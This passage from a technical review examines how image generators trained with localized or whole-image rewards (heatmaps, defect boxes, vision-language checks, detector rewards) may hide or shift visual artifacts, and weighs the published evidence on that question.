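No published study seems to have had people mark defects by region both before and after training a generator on a localized reward. Comparing those marks would measure migration directly. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, report whole-image scores for the generator they trained with box-based penalties. A few related experiments measure what happens in parts of an image that get no feedback or the wrong kind, with mixed results.

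*DenseDPO* (2025) found a way that training could damage artifact-free regions. It measured the training signal on the FLUX image generator from pairs in which the dispreferred image had a blurred area. Ideally, DPO would have nothing to correct outside the blur, but the generator's prediction error there was larger for the dispreferred image. Because DPO trains the generator to increase its error on that image, it would push the generator toward worse predictions in the unblurred areas too. This effect grew as the blur became more severe.

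This suggests that a bad hand could harm a good chair in the same image simply because DPO treats the whole image as the worse one. The measurement was of the training signal, not the finished images, so the amount of visible damage is unknown. The result also may not apply to DRaFT, which follows the gradient of a reward.

In *InpaintDPO*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) report deterioration in a region that received no feedback. Their generator draws a background around a supplied subject, such as a digital camera. They trained it on people's choices between backgrounds and excluded the subject's pixels from the preference loss. They say that with this loss alone, the generator gradually got worse at preserving the subject, but they give no figure for that run.

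They then added a second loss that applied the generator's original training objective to the subject. With both losses, the measured extension of the subject beyond its proper outline was 5.6 percent, compared with 8.4 percent before training. This is the closest parallel to an unflagged region that gets worse because training does not cover it. But preserving a supplied object differs from drawing a new one, and a less exact copy of a camera is not necessarily malformed.

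In other cases, improvements spread. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas*, studied generators that write words in images. One baseline used a text-reading program as the reward, which compared the words it read with the requested ones but did not directly score the shapes of the letters. The team then used prompts that didn't require any text and had a separate model judge the letters that appeared anyway. After training, the average quality of this unrequested lettering rose from 0.281 to 0.365 for FLUX.1-dev, but only from 0.252 to 0.273 for English text from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator.

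The average left out images without text, so a generator could also improve it by omitting its worst lettering. The team's own method, which rewards each piece of text separately, reached 0.653 on FLUX.1-dev. However, that reward covered any unrequested text in the training images, and the same model supplied the reward and judged the results.

Hu and colleagues point out that text rewards do not directly constrain the background, so they penalized drift from the base model twice as heavily there as in the text. Their main comparisons score only the text, so they don't show whether the background got worse. The spread of improvement from requested to unrequested letters is also an easy case, because the generator uses much the same skill for both. Hands and chair legs have less in common, so repairing one may do little for the other.

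## Reinforcement learning with heatmaps and defect boxes

Plain GRPO applies one score to every part of an image. Two newer methods, DenseFlow-GRPO and BoxFlow-GRPO, use an aid's heatmap or defect boxes to give each location its own score. Most reported tests of the trained generators used measures that rate whole images, which reveal little about where the remaining defects are.

### One advantage per location

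In the earlier example of GRPO, four violinist images score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the best one gets an advantage of +1.34. The update makes every part of that image more likely, even if the hand is malformed. Guo and colleagues designed DenseFlow-GRPO to avoid this. For the pixel at height h and width w, they add a local reward to the whole-image reward R:

R_D(h, w) = R + R_P(h, w)

The advantage compares this sum with the sums at the same pixel in the other images of the group:

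A(h, w) = (R_D(h, w) − group mean at that pixel) / group standard deviation at that pixel

R comes from the scores that the paper's vision-language model, ImageDoctor, gives the image, and R_P comes from its heatmap. The paper has no formula for turning the heatmap into R_P, but the simplest choice would be to make R_P the negative of the heatmap value. Suppose the best violinist image has fused fingers with a heatmap value of 0.9, while the other three have 0 at those pixels. The sums of R and R_P at those pixels are then 0.0, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so the best image's advantage at the fingers drops to −1.45. Training would discourage those fingers while still reinforcing the rest of the image, where the advantage stays at +1.34.

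GRPO multiplies each advantage by a ratio, the probability of a denoising step under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the image. DenseFlow-GRPO uses the whole image's ratio at every pixel, but each pixel's gradient passes only through that pixel's own probability. Guo and colleagues found this more stable than computing a separate ratio for each pixel.

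### The heatmap in the public code

Zhang and colleagues examined the public training code for DenseFlow-GRPO and report that it works differently. According to them, the code computes one ordinary advantage A for the whole image and uses the heatmap H only to scale the loss:

loss ∝ −A · ratio · (1 − H)

A pixel with a heatmap value of 0.9 therefore gets a tenth of the normal update. In the best violinist image, the fused fingers would get 1.34 × 0.1 ≈ +0.13, so training would still encourage them slightly. In the worst image, with an advantage of −1.34, training would discourage correctly drawn fingers by the full 1.34 and fused fingers by only 0.13.

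The generator can still learn to draw better hands this way. If the whole-image score tends to be higher when the hands are correct, the updates reinforce correct hands on balance. But the generator learns little from malformed hands, and the heatmap itself adds no consistent pressure to repair defects or conceal them. This is because the scaling favours low heatmap values in above-average images and high values in below-average ones. A bent chair leg that the heatmap misses gets the full update in either direction, like any correct region.

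It is unclear whether Guo and colleagues' published results came from this code or from the formula in the paper. If they came from the code, they can't show whether rewarding a cleaner heatmap moves defects, because the generator never received that reward.

### Penalties from defect boxes

BoxFlow-GRPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, subtracts a penalty wherever the detector they trained on SDG-30K has drawn a box. At each location in the latent, the program takes the highest importance score among the artifact boxes covering it and divides by 100 to get W_art. It does the same for boxes that mark a mismatch with the prompt, to get W_mis. The local reward is

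R_D(h, w) = R − α_art · W_art(h, w) − α_mis · W_mis(h, w)

Each α is the standard deviation of R in the group multiplied by a fixed coefficient, 0.5 for artifacts and 0.05 for mismatches, so the penalties grow when the whole-image rewards vary more. The program then normalizes R_D at each location across the eight images in the group, as in the published DenseFlow-GRPO formula.

If the group's standard deviation is 0.2, α_art is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The costs are then:

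| Defect in the violinist image | Importance | Cost at its location |
|---|---|---|
| Fused fingers | 80 | 0.08 |
| Warped chair in the background | 30 | 0.03 |
| Bent chair leg that the detector misses | – | 0 |

These penalties are small compared with the differences in the whole-image reward. Even an importance of 100 gives a penalty of only half a standard deviation. Suppose the fused fingers appear in an image whose whole-image reward is one standard deviation above the mean, and no other image in the group has a box there. The advantage at the fingers falls from 1 to about 0.68, so training still encourages them, though less than the rest of the image. In an image of exactly average reward, the advantage is about −0.35 at the fingers and about 0 elsewhere.

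The missed chair leg gets the whole image's advantage. R comes from UnifiedReward, a model that scores the whole image and may give a lower score because of the bent leg, but the boxes add no penalty for it.

Background defects count for less because their importance scores are lower by design and because the training objective averages over locations, so a defect's total weight depends on the area of its box. If the fingers cover 40 latent locations and the background chair covers 10, the total penalties are 40 × 0.08 = 3.2 and 10 × 0.03 = 0.3. The total penalty for the fingers is more than ten times that for the chair, although the penalty per location is less than three times as large.

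Zhang and colleagues corrected for the difference in area between the two types of defect. An average mismatch box covers 9.90 times the area of an artifact box, so they set the mismatch coefficient to a tenth of the artifact coefficient. They did not correct for differences in area between large and small artifacts.

The penalty also misses some defects where boxes overlap. Only the highest importance counts at each location, so a less important defect inside an existing box adds nothing to the penalty. For example, a generator could smear the part of the violin bow inside the box around the fingers without increasing the penalty.

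### How local rewards affect migration

Selecting images for clean hands can make backgrounds worse if the two are negatively correlated, because each image is kept or discarded as a whole (see the theory section). A local penalty weakens this effect, since a box around the hand lowers the advantage there without changing it in the background. But the whole-image reward R still applies everywhere, so any negative correlation between R and background quality remains. Training on the hand can also damage a chair in the background through shared weights, unless the reward penalizes that damage.

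Comparing the same location across images causes a different problem, which Li and colleagues point out in *Diagnose-to-Generate*. Random noise in the early denoising steps can shift the layout, so a location may show a hand in one image and a wall in another. If the hand is malformed, the penalty gives it a lower score than the wall, and the update favours the wall at that spot. Training could then reduce the penalty by moving or hiding hands without learning to draw them better.

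To solve this, they give all images in a group the same early steps, without added noise, and let them diverge only once the layout has formed. The hands then stay in roughly the same place, so the comparison is mostly between better and worse hands. This probably also makes it harder for the generator to avoid penalties by changing the composition, but it may prevent it from correcting errors that arise early, such as a third arm.

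Li and colleagues also ignore the detector's findings when its confidence is below 0.3, which can happen if the subject is heavily hidden or ambiguous. This avoids penalties based on unreliable boxes. But a malformed hand gets the full structural penalty at a confidence of 0.31 and none at 0.29, so the generator could improve its reward by making hands slightly harder to judge.

*STAR* (Shen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses no defect detector. It computes one advantage for the whole image, then multiplies it at each location by a factor between 1 and a chosen maximum. The factor is larger where the generator's internal attention links the location more strongly to the important words in the prompt. For the violinist, the named chair would get a stronger update than the unnamed floorboards. The background therefore changes less, whether the change improves it or harms it.

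*SpatialFlow-GRPO* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) trains generators that edit existing pictures. Its reward model scores each edited region separately and also scores how well the background has been preserved. Every location outside the region boxes uses the background score, which should fall if the edit bends a chair leg that the instruction did not mention. The method compares regions by label as well as by position, for instance one edited skirt with another.

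This score is possible because an editor starts from a source image that shows what the background should look like. A generator that starts from noise has no such image, though the base model's output can stand in for one, as in Focus-N-Fix. BoxFlow-GRPO includes no such comparison.

### Results of the two methods

Guo and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,300 steps and tested it on DrawBench, a standard set of prompts. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.818 for the base model to 1.100 with DenseFlow-GRPO. Plain GRPO with ImageDoctor's scores but no heatmap reached 1.029, so the heatmap accounts for about a quarter of the gain. The two other measures, CLIPScore for matching the prompt and UnifiedReward for overall quality, also rose slightly more with the heatmap than without it.

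None of the three measures counts artifacts. ImageReward is an especially weak check because its scores rose abnormally in the DiffDoctor experiments while the images were collapsing. Guo and colleagues show examples of local flaws disappearing, but they did not have people count defects before and after training.

Zhang and colleagues later compared the methods on FLUX.1-dev after 500 training steps and on Qwen-Image after 1,200. One of their measures was Forensic-Chat, a detector of generated images that they had not used in the training. The table shows the average probability it gave that an image was real.

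| Training method | Source of the reward | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.211 | 0.230 |
| Plain GRPO | UnifiedReward | 0.149 | 0.177 |
| Plain GRPO | ImageDoctor scores | 0.201 | – |
| DenseFlow-GRPO | ImageDoctor scores and heatmap | 0.199 | 0.195 |
| BoxFlow-GRPO | UnifiedReward and defect boxes | 0.228 | 0.237 |

DenseFlow-GRPO and BoxFlow-GRPO started from different whole-image rewards, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of heatmaps or boxes. It is fairer to compare rows that share a whole-image reward. On FLUX.1-dev, adding the heatmap to ImageDoctor's scores made almost no difference (0.201 and 0.199), which is unsurprising if the heatmap only scaled the updates. Adding boxes to UnifiedReward raised the figure from 0.149 to 0.228.

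The two studies don't necessarily conflict. DenseFlow-GRPO also raised FLUX.1-dev's CLIPScore from 0.912 to 0.945, so its images matched their prompts better even though they looked slightly less real. But UnifiedReward, one of the measures that improved in Guo and colleagues' test, was a poor guide to realism. Training FLUX.1-dev directly on a version of it lowered the realism score by 29 percent.

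### What a realism score shows about migration

A held-out score for the whole image can detect damage from training that the reward did not penalize, as in the fall to 0.149. Zhang and colleagues describe images drifting toward an illustrated or anime-like style, which is a global change rather than a movement of defects between regions.

A higher score is harder to interpret, because hands could improve enough to raise it even if more chairs were malformed. The increase from 0.211 to 0.228 could therefore reflect either general improvement or partial migration. It counts against migration only if migration would have caused defects numerous or obvious enough to outweigh the repairs.

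The realism detector may also respond to things that have little to do with artifacts, such as lighting, photographic grain or a smooth finish. BoxFlow-GRPO may have scored well largely because it prevented the drift in style. The defect detector's instructions list overly smooth textures as artifacts, so its boxes could plausibly discourage an illustrated look.

BoxFlow-GRPO may also have preserved realism simply by changing the generator less. On Qwen-Image, plain GRPO with UnifiedReward raised the preference score HPSv3 by 16.1 percent, while BoxFlow-GRPO raised it by only 1.4 percent. Stopping the plain run earlier might have preserved realism too. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the methods at the same distance from the base model, so it is unclear how much the boxes themselves helped.

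### Choosing the coefficients

Zhang and colleagues tried three coefficients for mismatches (0.25, 0.05 and 0.025) while keeping the artifact coefficient at 0.5. The realism scores were 0.217, 0.228 and 0.226, all above the base model's 0.211. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on one setting, but the scores vary by 0.011 between settings, which is not much smaller than the best setting's gain of 0.017.

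Only the middle setting improved all five measures, and the main results use that setting. The comparison used the same DrawBench evaluation set as the main test, so the main results are probably slightly better than what the method would achieve on new prompts.

They did not vary the artifact coefficient, though doing so would tell us more about migration. If stronger artifact penalties pushed defects into regions where the detector performs poorly, the number of real defects there should rise with the coefficient. To test this, people would have to count defects by region at each setting.

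### Checking with the same detector

The re-diagnosis test in the appendix is more directly circular. Zhang and colleagues used their detector to find defects in existing images, gave its boxes and descriptions to the image editor GPT-Image-1.5, and ran the same detector on the edited images. They compared the results with those from editing guided by ImageDoctor and editing based only on the original caption. The test did not involve the generator trained with BoxFlow-GRPO.

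| Guidance for the editor | Fewer boxes after editing | Lower total importance after editing |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's own boxes and descriptions | 37.55% | 42.37% |
| ImageDoctor's heatmap and text | 25.81% | 30.36% |
| The caption alone | 30.71% | 34.17% |

Caption-only editing, which used no feedback from either detector, achieved most of the reduction. The detector's guidance added about 7 percentage points. Those points could have come from repairing the marked defects or from changing them so that the detector no longer recognized them. The second count excludes any new defect that the detector can't find.

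Zhang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the totals can't rule out biases tied to particular parts of an image, such as a detector that repeatedly reacts to hands and faces.

The average importance of the remaining boxes also fell, by about 8 percent with the detector's guidance and about 5 percent with caption-only editing. This could reflect a shift toward minor background defects, but it would also happen if the editor repaired the serious ones first.

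A separate human comparison avoids the circularity. Two people judged 873 pairs of edited images without knowing which method had produced each image. In the comparison with ImageDoctor, they preferred the images made with the detector's guidance in 11.0 percent of pairs and the ImageDoctor images in 3.9 percent. Against caption-only editing, the figures were 10.3 and 2.75 percent. The guidance thus produced some visible improvement, but the judges rated at least 85 percent of the pairs in each comparison equally good.

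Li and colleagues tested a trained generator with both the detector used in training and a separate one. The share of FLUX.1-dev images that the training detector flagged for a structural defect fell from 37.8 to 14.4 percent, a reduction of 62 percent. The share flagged by HumanRefiner, a detector specializing in human figures, fell from 57.8 to 25.2 percent, a reduction of 56 percent. In a blinded study, people preferred the method's images in 82.5 percent of comparisons.

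The similar reductions are good evidence that most of the gain on human figures was real. If the generator had mainly learned to evade its own detector, a different detector should have found much less improvement, unless the two shared weaknesses. But HumanRefiner specializes in defects in human figures, which the training detector already finds well. Migration would most likely show up as more malformed objects, which the training detector finds less reliably. HumanRefiner would miss them, and the preference votes don't count them separately.

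### From critiques to preference pairs

Feedback about defects can also produce training examples without becoming a reward itself. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization*, call their version RPO. It works as follows:

1. A vision-language model writes a critique of how an image fails to match its prompt.
2. A second model turns the critique into short editing instructions.
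3. An image editor carries them out, keeping most of the original image.
4. A reward model decides which of the two images is better.
5. The generator trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization.

The team also tried generating the instructions from heatmaps of mismatched regions together with lists of mismatched words. Critiques from LLaVA-Critic, an open model, led to edited images with higher average rewards, so the final method uses text instead of heatmaps.

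The critiques concern mismatches more than artifacts. A critique of the violinist image might lead to an instruction to turn the green coat blue. If the editor also bends a second chair leg, the two images in the pair differ in both coat and leg, and the reward model's score reflects both changes together. If the model scores the edited image higher for the blue coat and doesn't penalize the leg, the generator is trained on a pair in which the preferred image has the newly bent leg.

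How often this happens depends more on the reward model than on the critique. The critique influences how the images in a pair differ, but the reward model determines which one wins. Only about 60 percent of edited images scored higher than the originals on ImageReward, and the rest stayed in the data as the losing images despite the critique and the edit.

In the main comparison, Zhao and colleagues started with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 already trained on 100,000 human-labelled pairs. Adding 100,000 RPO pairs raised its ImageReward score from 0.278 to 0.440, compared with 0.364 for a model trained on 200,000 human-labelled pairs. The two models were nearly equal on PickScore, another preference model, at 20.75 and 20.74. If ImageReward also labelled the RPO pairs, as the 60 percent figure suggests, part of the larger gain in ImageReward score is circular. None of the four evaluation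 scores measures local artifacts separately.

### Finer feedback over time

A reward can also reflect how much each denoising step improved the image. *DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this without heatmaps. After each step, it predicts the finished image that the current latent would lead to and scores that image. The reward for the step is the change in this score. If the predicted image scores 0.50 before a step and 0.60 after it, that step gets 0.10. In plain GRPO, every step gets the final image's advantage.

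The finer signal improved the scores used in training but sometimes lowered image quality. The table compares training on this signal with plain GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The base model scored 4.07 on DeQA, a separate quality model.

| Training task | Task score, plain GRPO | Task score, DenseGRPO | DeQA, plain GRPO | DeQA, DenseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct objects, counts and positions | 0.95 | 0.97 | 4.01 | 3.83 |
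| Readable text | 0.92 | 0.95 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Human preference (PickScore) | 23.31 | 24.64 | 4.22 | 4.06 |

Deng and colleagues describe the result as slight reward hacking in some tasks. They believe a more precise signal helps the generator learn but may also make it overfit the reward model. Other measures were more favourable. In the preference task, for instance, a separate aesthetic score rose from 5.92 to 6.35.

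DenseGRPO also reached higher task scores and drifted slightly further from the base model, which the team attributes to the noise settings it uses for exploration. The earlier experiments with a KL penalty suggest that plain GRPO might have lost as much quality if it had been trained long enough to reach the same scores.

Feedback that locates defects more precisely may carry the same risk. A box around a hand directs the update to the relevant pixels, which should speed up repair if the detector is right. But if a change in texture can fool the detector, the generator should also find that change sooner. DenseGRPO doesn't test this, because its reward still covers the whole image at every step.

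## Training on preference scores and vision-language checks

Preference rewards and vision-language checks give an image one score, which doesn't show where its defects are. When Hong and colleagues trained a generator on four such rewards, it produced malformed objects and bodies with every one. Adding their own check, ArtifactReward, raised the realism scores that other models gave the images. But the study reports no human ratings of the trained generators and no counts of defects by region.

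### One generator, four rewards

The generator was Janus-Pro, an open model that builds an image from a sequence of tokens, as a language model builds a text, instead of denoising it. Hong and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps on each of these rewards:

- HPS, a preference reward that favours attractive images
- GDino, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are there
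- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and GDino together

Each reward mainly improved what it measured. Training on HPS raised the HPS score and a separate aesthetic score, but it lowered the scores for correct objects and prompt match and made the colours oversaturated. The measures in that run collapsed soon after step 1,200. Training on GDino or ORM made the requested objects appear more reliably, in simple scenes built around them, but lowered the scores for preference, aesthetics and image quality. Combining the rewards gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours were still oversaturated.

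Under all four rewards, tennis rackets came out warped, limbs and outlines appeared twice, and different things merged, such as a human body with a bear's head. These defects were often in the objects the prompt requested, not in background details.

The published examples don't include the base model's images, so they can't show whether training made artifacts more common. EvalAlign, a benchmark in the supplement by Hong and colleagues, uses a fine-tuned vision-language model to score how faithfully each image matches reality. The base model scored 0.764 and the four trained versions scored between 0.756 and 0.784, which suggests that training mostly didn't make artifacts more common. A fifth version, trained on the four-part reward of an earlier method, T2I-R1, scored 0.769, so adding more rewards of the same kind hardly helped. ArtifactReward's own score did not rise meaningfully in the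 four runs either.

Those figures are for the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. Training on HPS alone may have done some harm to the 7-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o's realism score for that version's images fell from 0.547 to 0.475, while the aesthetic score rose from 0.553 to 0.653.

### Rewards that barely respond to artifacts

To find out why the artifacts persisted, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but people had judged one free of artifacts and the other to contain them. They then checked which image each reward scored higher. The accuracy in the last column counts a tie as half a success.

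| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
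| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

A score unrelated to artifacts would reach about 0.50, give or take 0.035 by chance, so HPS did no better than random guessing. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA did worse, perhaps because the flawed images in these pairs tended to be more colourful or elaborate.

GDino and ORM failed differently, giving both images the same score in more than 70 percent of pairs. When they scored the two images differently, the clean image scored higher about three times out of four.

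A simple case shows what these numbers mean for training. If GRPO compares only two images, the one with the higher score gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, while a tie gives both 0. The average advantage of the clean image is then

(pairs where it scores higher − pairs where it scores lower) / 202

This is 0.07 for HPS, 0.16 for GDino and 0.60 for ArtifactReward. Training on HPS is therefore hardly more likely to reinforce an image of a violinist with normal fingers than one with fused fingers. Colour and lighting, which do affect the HPS score, determine most of the update.

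This is neglect rather than migration. The detection rate is close to zero for both hands and chairs, so replacing a bad hand with a bad chair would bring almost no increase in reward. Training on HPS could still add artifacts as a side effect, for instance by filling the background with detail, but the reward would not be pushing them out of any region.

However, the average could also be near 0.50 if the reward penalized malformed faces and favoured malformed furniture. Hong and colleagues did not sort the pairs by the type or location of the defect, so their test can't rule this out.

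### Tuning a question on 200 images

ArtifactReward uses an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and leaves its weights unchanged. Hong and colleagues optimized only the wording of the question, using about 200 generated images that people had labelled as clean or flawed:

1. The program starts with a short question about whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts.
2. It puts the question to the model for each labelled image and collects the wrong answers.
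3. A language model reviews samples of these mistakes, explains what is wrong with the question and rewrites it.
4. The program scores every version, keeps the best few and repeats the process.

The score for a question adds up, over the labelled images,

y · log(p_yes) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p_yes)

where y is 1 for a flawed image and 0 for a clean one, and p_yes is the probability of "yes" as a share of "yes" and "no" combined. A flawed image adds −0.22 if p_yes is 0.8 but −1.61 if it is 0.2, so confident mistakes cost the most.

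The optimized question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. It doesn't mention hands or limbs, but its general reference to anomalies should cover them.

Hong and colleagues don't state whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the images used to tune the question. Any overlap would inflate the accuracy of 0.80, but probably not by much, because rewording a question leaves little room for memorizing images. The check still scored the flawed image higher in 39 pairs, almost a fifth of the total.

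### Realism gains and their judges

The team then added ArtifactReward to each of the earlier rewards and trained Janus-Pro again. The table shows realism scores on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates the images.

| Training reward | 1B, without ArtifactReward | 1B, with it | 7B, without | 7B, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.3550 | – | 0.5470 | – |
| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.5760 | 0.4745 | 0.6605 |
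| GDino | 0.4100 | 0.5550 | 0.5170 | 0.6295 |
| ORM | 0.4750 | 0.5600 | 0.5800 | 0.6355 |
| HPS + GDino | 0.4805 | 0.5765 | 0.5697 | 0.6470 |
| T2I-R1 (four rewards) | 0.4945 | 0.5580 | 0.5925 | 0.6450 |

Realism improved in every row, and prompt consistency on the same benchmark rose in nine of the ten comparisons. The aesthetic score usually fell, for example from 0.6115 to 0.5470 in the smaller HPS model. Hong and colleagues attribute the gains to fewer distortions and less saturated colours.

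The realism score can't separate these two causes, and GPT-4o may be much better at judging colour than structure. In Burgess and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o found few malformed bodies unless it was given labelled examples and enlarged crops. Some of the gain in realism could therefore come from the calmer colours alone.

The EvalAlign results are better evidence that structure improved. With ArtifactReward, the smaller HPS model's score rose from 0.757 to 0.930, a much larger change than any of the earlier rewards produced. But EvalAlign also relies on a vision-language model, which may share weaknesses with the one that supplied the reward. Vision-language judges can also give inflated scores to manipulated images. On a third benchmark, which uses two other fine-tuned models, the gains in perceived quality were small, and the score of the 7B model trained on HPS and GDino fell slightly, from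 0.4615 to 0.4558.

People labelled the clean and flawed images for the study, but it reports no human ratings of the trained generators' output. It also doesn't report a longer run to test whether the check eventually fails, which would matter because the DiffDoctor experiments looked good at first and produced damaged images later. The HPS run that collapsed after 1,200 steps would be a natural choice for this test.

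ArtifactReward could also create an incentive to move artifacts from people to furniture if, like some other aids, it detects malformed people better than malformed furniture. The published benchmarks score whole images, so they can't rule this out.

### A preference reward built from five million votes

HPS is a fairly old preference reward, and a better one might respond more to artifacts. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a new reward on about five million votes from Arena, a site where people compare images from two unnamed generators. They used it to train FLUX.2-dev, a recent generator, with a method that also compares images within a group.

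With this reward alone, the score kept rising while image quality soon levelled off and then declined. The best version from the run won only 50.7 percent of comparisons with the base model, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Ideogram-4, another recent generator, won 26.6 percent after the same training.

The team then added vision-language checklists. One covered whether everything the prompt requested was present, and another, used only for prompts that called for strict adherence, covered unwanted additions. FLUX.2-dev's win rate rose to 64.2 percent. The team examined 205 of the remaining failures and found two recurring problems: photographic images where the prompt had specified another style, and garbled lettering that nobody had requested.

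In one image, the lettering appeared on a napkin. This looks somewhat like migration, because it is a new local defect in a part of the picture that the prompt left open. However, Ban and colleagues attribute it to encouragement from certain reward models, not to repairs elsewhere. They also don't report how often the base model produced such lettering, which is needed to measure an increase.

They next had a vision-language model look for both problems, and tried two ways of using its answers. In the additive version, an image earned extra reward for passing the check. In the other version, failing the check only cancelled a positive preference score. If z is an image's preference score relative to the average and v is 1 when the check finds a problem, the score becomes

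z − v · max(z, 0)

A violinist image with z = 1.2 and garbled letters on the music stand would drop to 0, while one with z = −0.5 would stay at −0.5. Passing the check does not by itself raise an image's score.

This veto had a win rate of 63.5 percent, compared with 52.6 percent for the additive version. The researchers chose a veto because an additive check gives the generator another score to exploit. But a veto still leaves an incentive for concealment, because the image keeps its full score of 1.2 if the letters change just enough for the check to miss them.

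The veto also did not raise the overall win rate above the 64.2 percent reached without it. It changed which comparisons the generator won, and more wins were due to clean text. Averaging the weights of the two trained generators raised the win rate to 66.0 percent.

Unlike Hong and colleagues, this team had people judge the final generator. In blind comparisons on Arena, it rated 69 points above the base model, which corresponds to winning about 60 percent of direct comparisons. That is good evidence that the generator improved overall. But as with DiffDoctor, people voted on whole images, so the votes can't rule out that some artifacts moved to unflagged regions.

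### A clock with the time written on it

A vision-language check can also fail because an image satisfies the question in an unintended way. Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, came across a clear example. Their method doesn't train the generator. It searches for a high-scoring image each time someone enters a prompt:

1. The program starts many candidate images from different noise.
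2. At each stage, a flow map, a network that can jump from a noisy image directly to a finished one, predicts how each candidate will turn out.
3. A vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about the predicted image. The score is the probability of "yes" as a share of "yes" and "no", the same form as in ArtifactReward with the answers swapped.
4. The program shifts each candidate in the direction that raises the score, and at intervals keeps only the best ones.

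For a clock showing exactly 4:45, the question was whether the analog clock showed 4:45. The search found an image in which "4:45" was written on the clock face but the hands pointed elsewhere. The reward-hacking survey by Wang and colleagues describes a similar result in trained generators, which produced huge text overlays to satisfy rewards for readable text.

One of two remedies Sabour and colleagues tried was to lengthen the question with conditions that ruled out specific tricks. This helped when there were only a few conditions, but with four or more the search tended to get stuck on mediocre images.

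The other remedy was to split the question into several and add up the scores. For the clock, the questions were whether the hour hand pointed between 4 and 5, whether the minute hand pointed at 9, and whether the second hand pointed at 12. Writing the time on the face no longer raised the score, because each question was about a hand. This method was more robust, but it required running the vision-language model several times per image.

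Splitting the question works well for a clock because the correct state of each part is known in advance. For artifacts, a developer would need a question for everything that could go wrong. Questions about fingers, faces and limbs would not cover the chair, so a defect there would not lower the image's score.

The clock is a single case, and the study doesn't report how often such cases occur. On a benchmark of 600 prompts, the same kind of search raised the share of requirements met, as judged by a separate model, from 58 to about 76 percent, so the images generally improved. The question for that benchmark also included an instruction to answer "no" if an image wasn't sharp, which should make the search less likely to use blur.

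Training could exploit the same loophole, but not necessarily as easily. The search only has to find a trick that works for one prompt, while a trained generator would have to learn one that works across many prompts. Written answers might be such a trick, since a generator could learn to label whatever the question is about.

### Rewarding images that pass for photographs

A developer can also check whether an image looks generated at all, instead of checking only for artifacts. *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used two detectors of synthetic images as rewards. Forensic-Chat, a vision-language model, detects visible signs such as greasy skin and malformed hands. OmniAID responds to noise and frequency patterns that people may not notice. A third score kept the images close to their prompts.

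The researchers describe the aim as helping the generator "escape" the detectors, which sounds as if it could teach the generator to hide artifacts instead of fixing them. For example, the generator could make OmniAID less likely to classify an image as synthetic by changing the fine noise and leaving fused fingers in place. To check for this, the researchers used evaluators that weren't used in training: Effort, another detector of synthetic images, and GPT-5, which both scored individual images and chose between generated images and real photographs.

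| Reward used to train FLUX.1-dev | Effort: probability of "real" | GPT-5 realism score | Wins against real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.85% | 43.03 | 12.61% |
| PickScore | 12.75% | 45.15 | 22.96% |
| HPSv2.1 | 11.46% | 39.00 | 19.12% |
| Synthetic-image detectors | 31.71% | 92.79 | 43.41% |

The improvement on Effort and GPT-5 shows that the generator learned more than the quirks of its two training detectors. But Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned the generator before the reinforcement learning, mostly on real photographs, so the detectors may not account for all of the improvement. The reinforcement learning lasted only about 230 steps, which gave the generator little time to find further weaknesses in the detectors. The detectors also stayed fixed, whereas the method Adv-GRPO keeps updating its reward during training.

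It is less clear that artifacts in the narrow sense became rarer. The paper emphasizes smooth skin and oily highlights, which affect texture across the whole image. Correcting those faults could lead GPT-5 to classify a picture as a photograph even if a chair in the background is still bent. The main comparisons all use models as judges, the human evaluations are in a supplement, and none of the scores in the table counts defects by location.

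### Larger reward models

Larger reward models might be harder to exploit than small ones. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. Each model receives a new image and a reference image for the same prompt, and the reward is its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the new image is better. The team used direct reward fine-tuning to train FLUX.1-dev and Seedream 3.0, a generator from ByteDance. People then checked whether the images showed what the prompts described.

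| Reward model | Accuracy on unfamiliar preference data | FLUX.1-dev prompt match | Seedream 3.0 prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2B | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4B | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8B | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26B | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Larger reward models generally led to better generators, especially for Seedream. More preference data also seems to help. The generator's win rate was 64.2 percent when Ban and colleagues trained their reward model on the full set of about five million votes, and 53.7 percent when they used 10,000.

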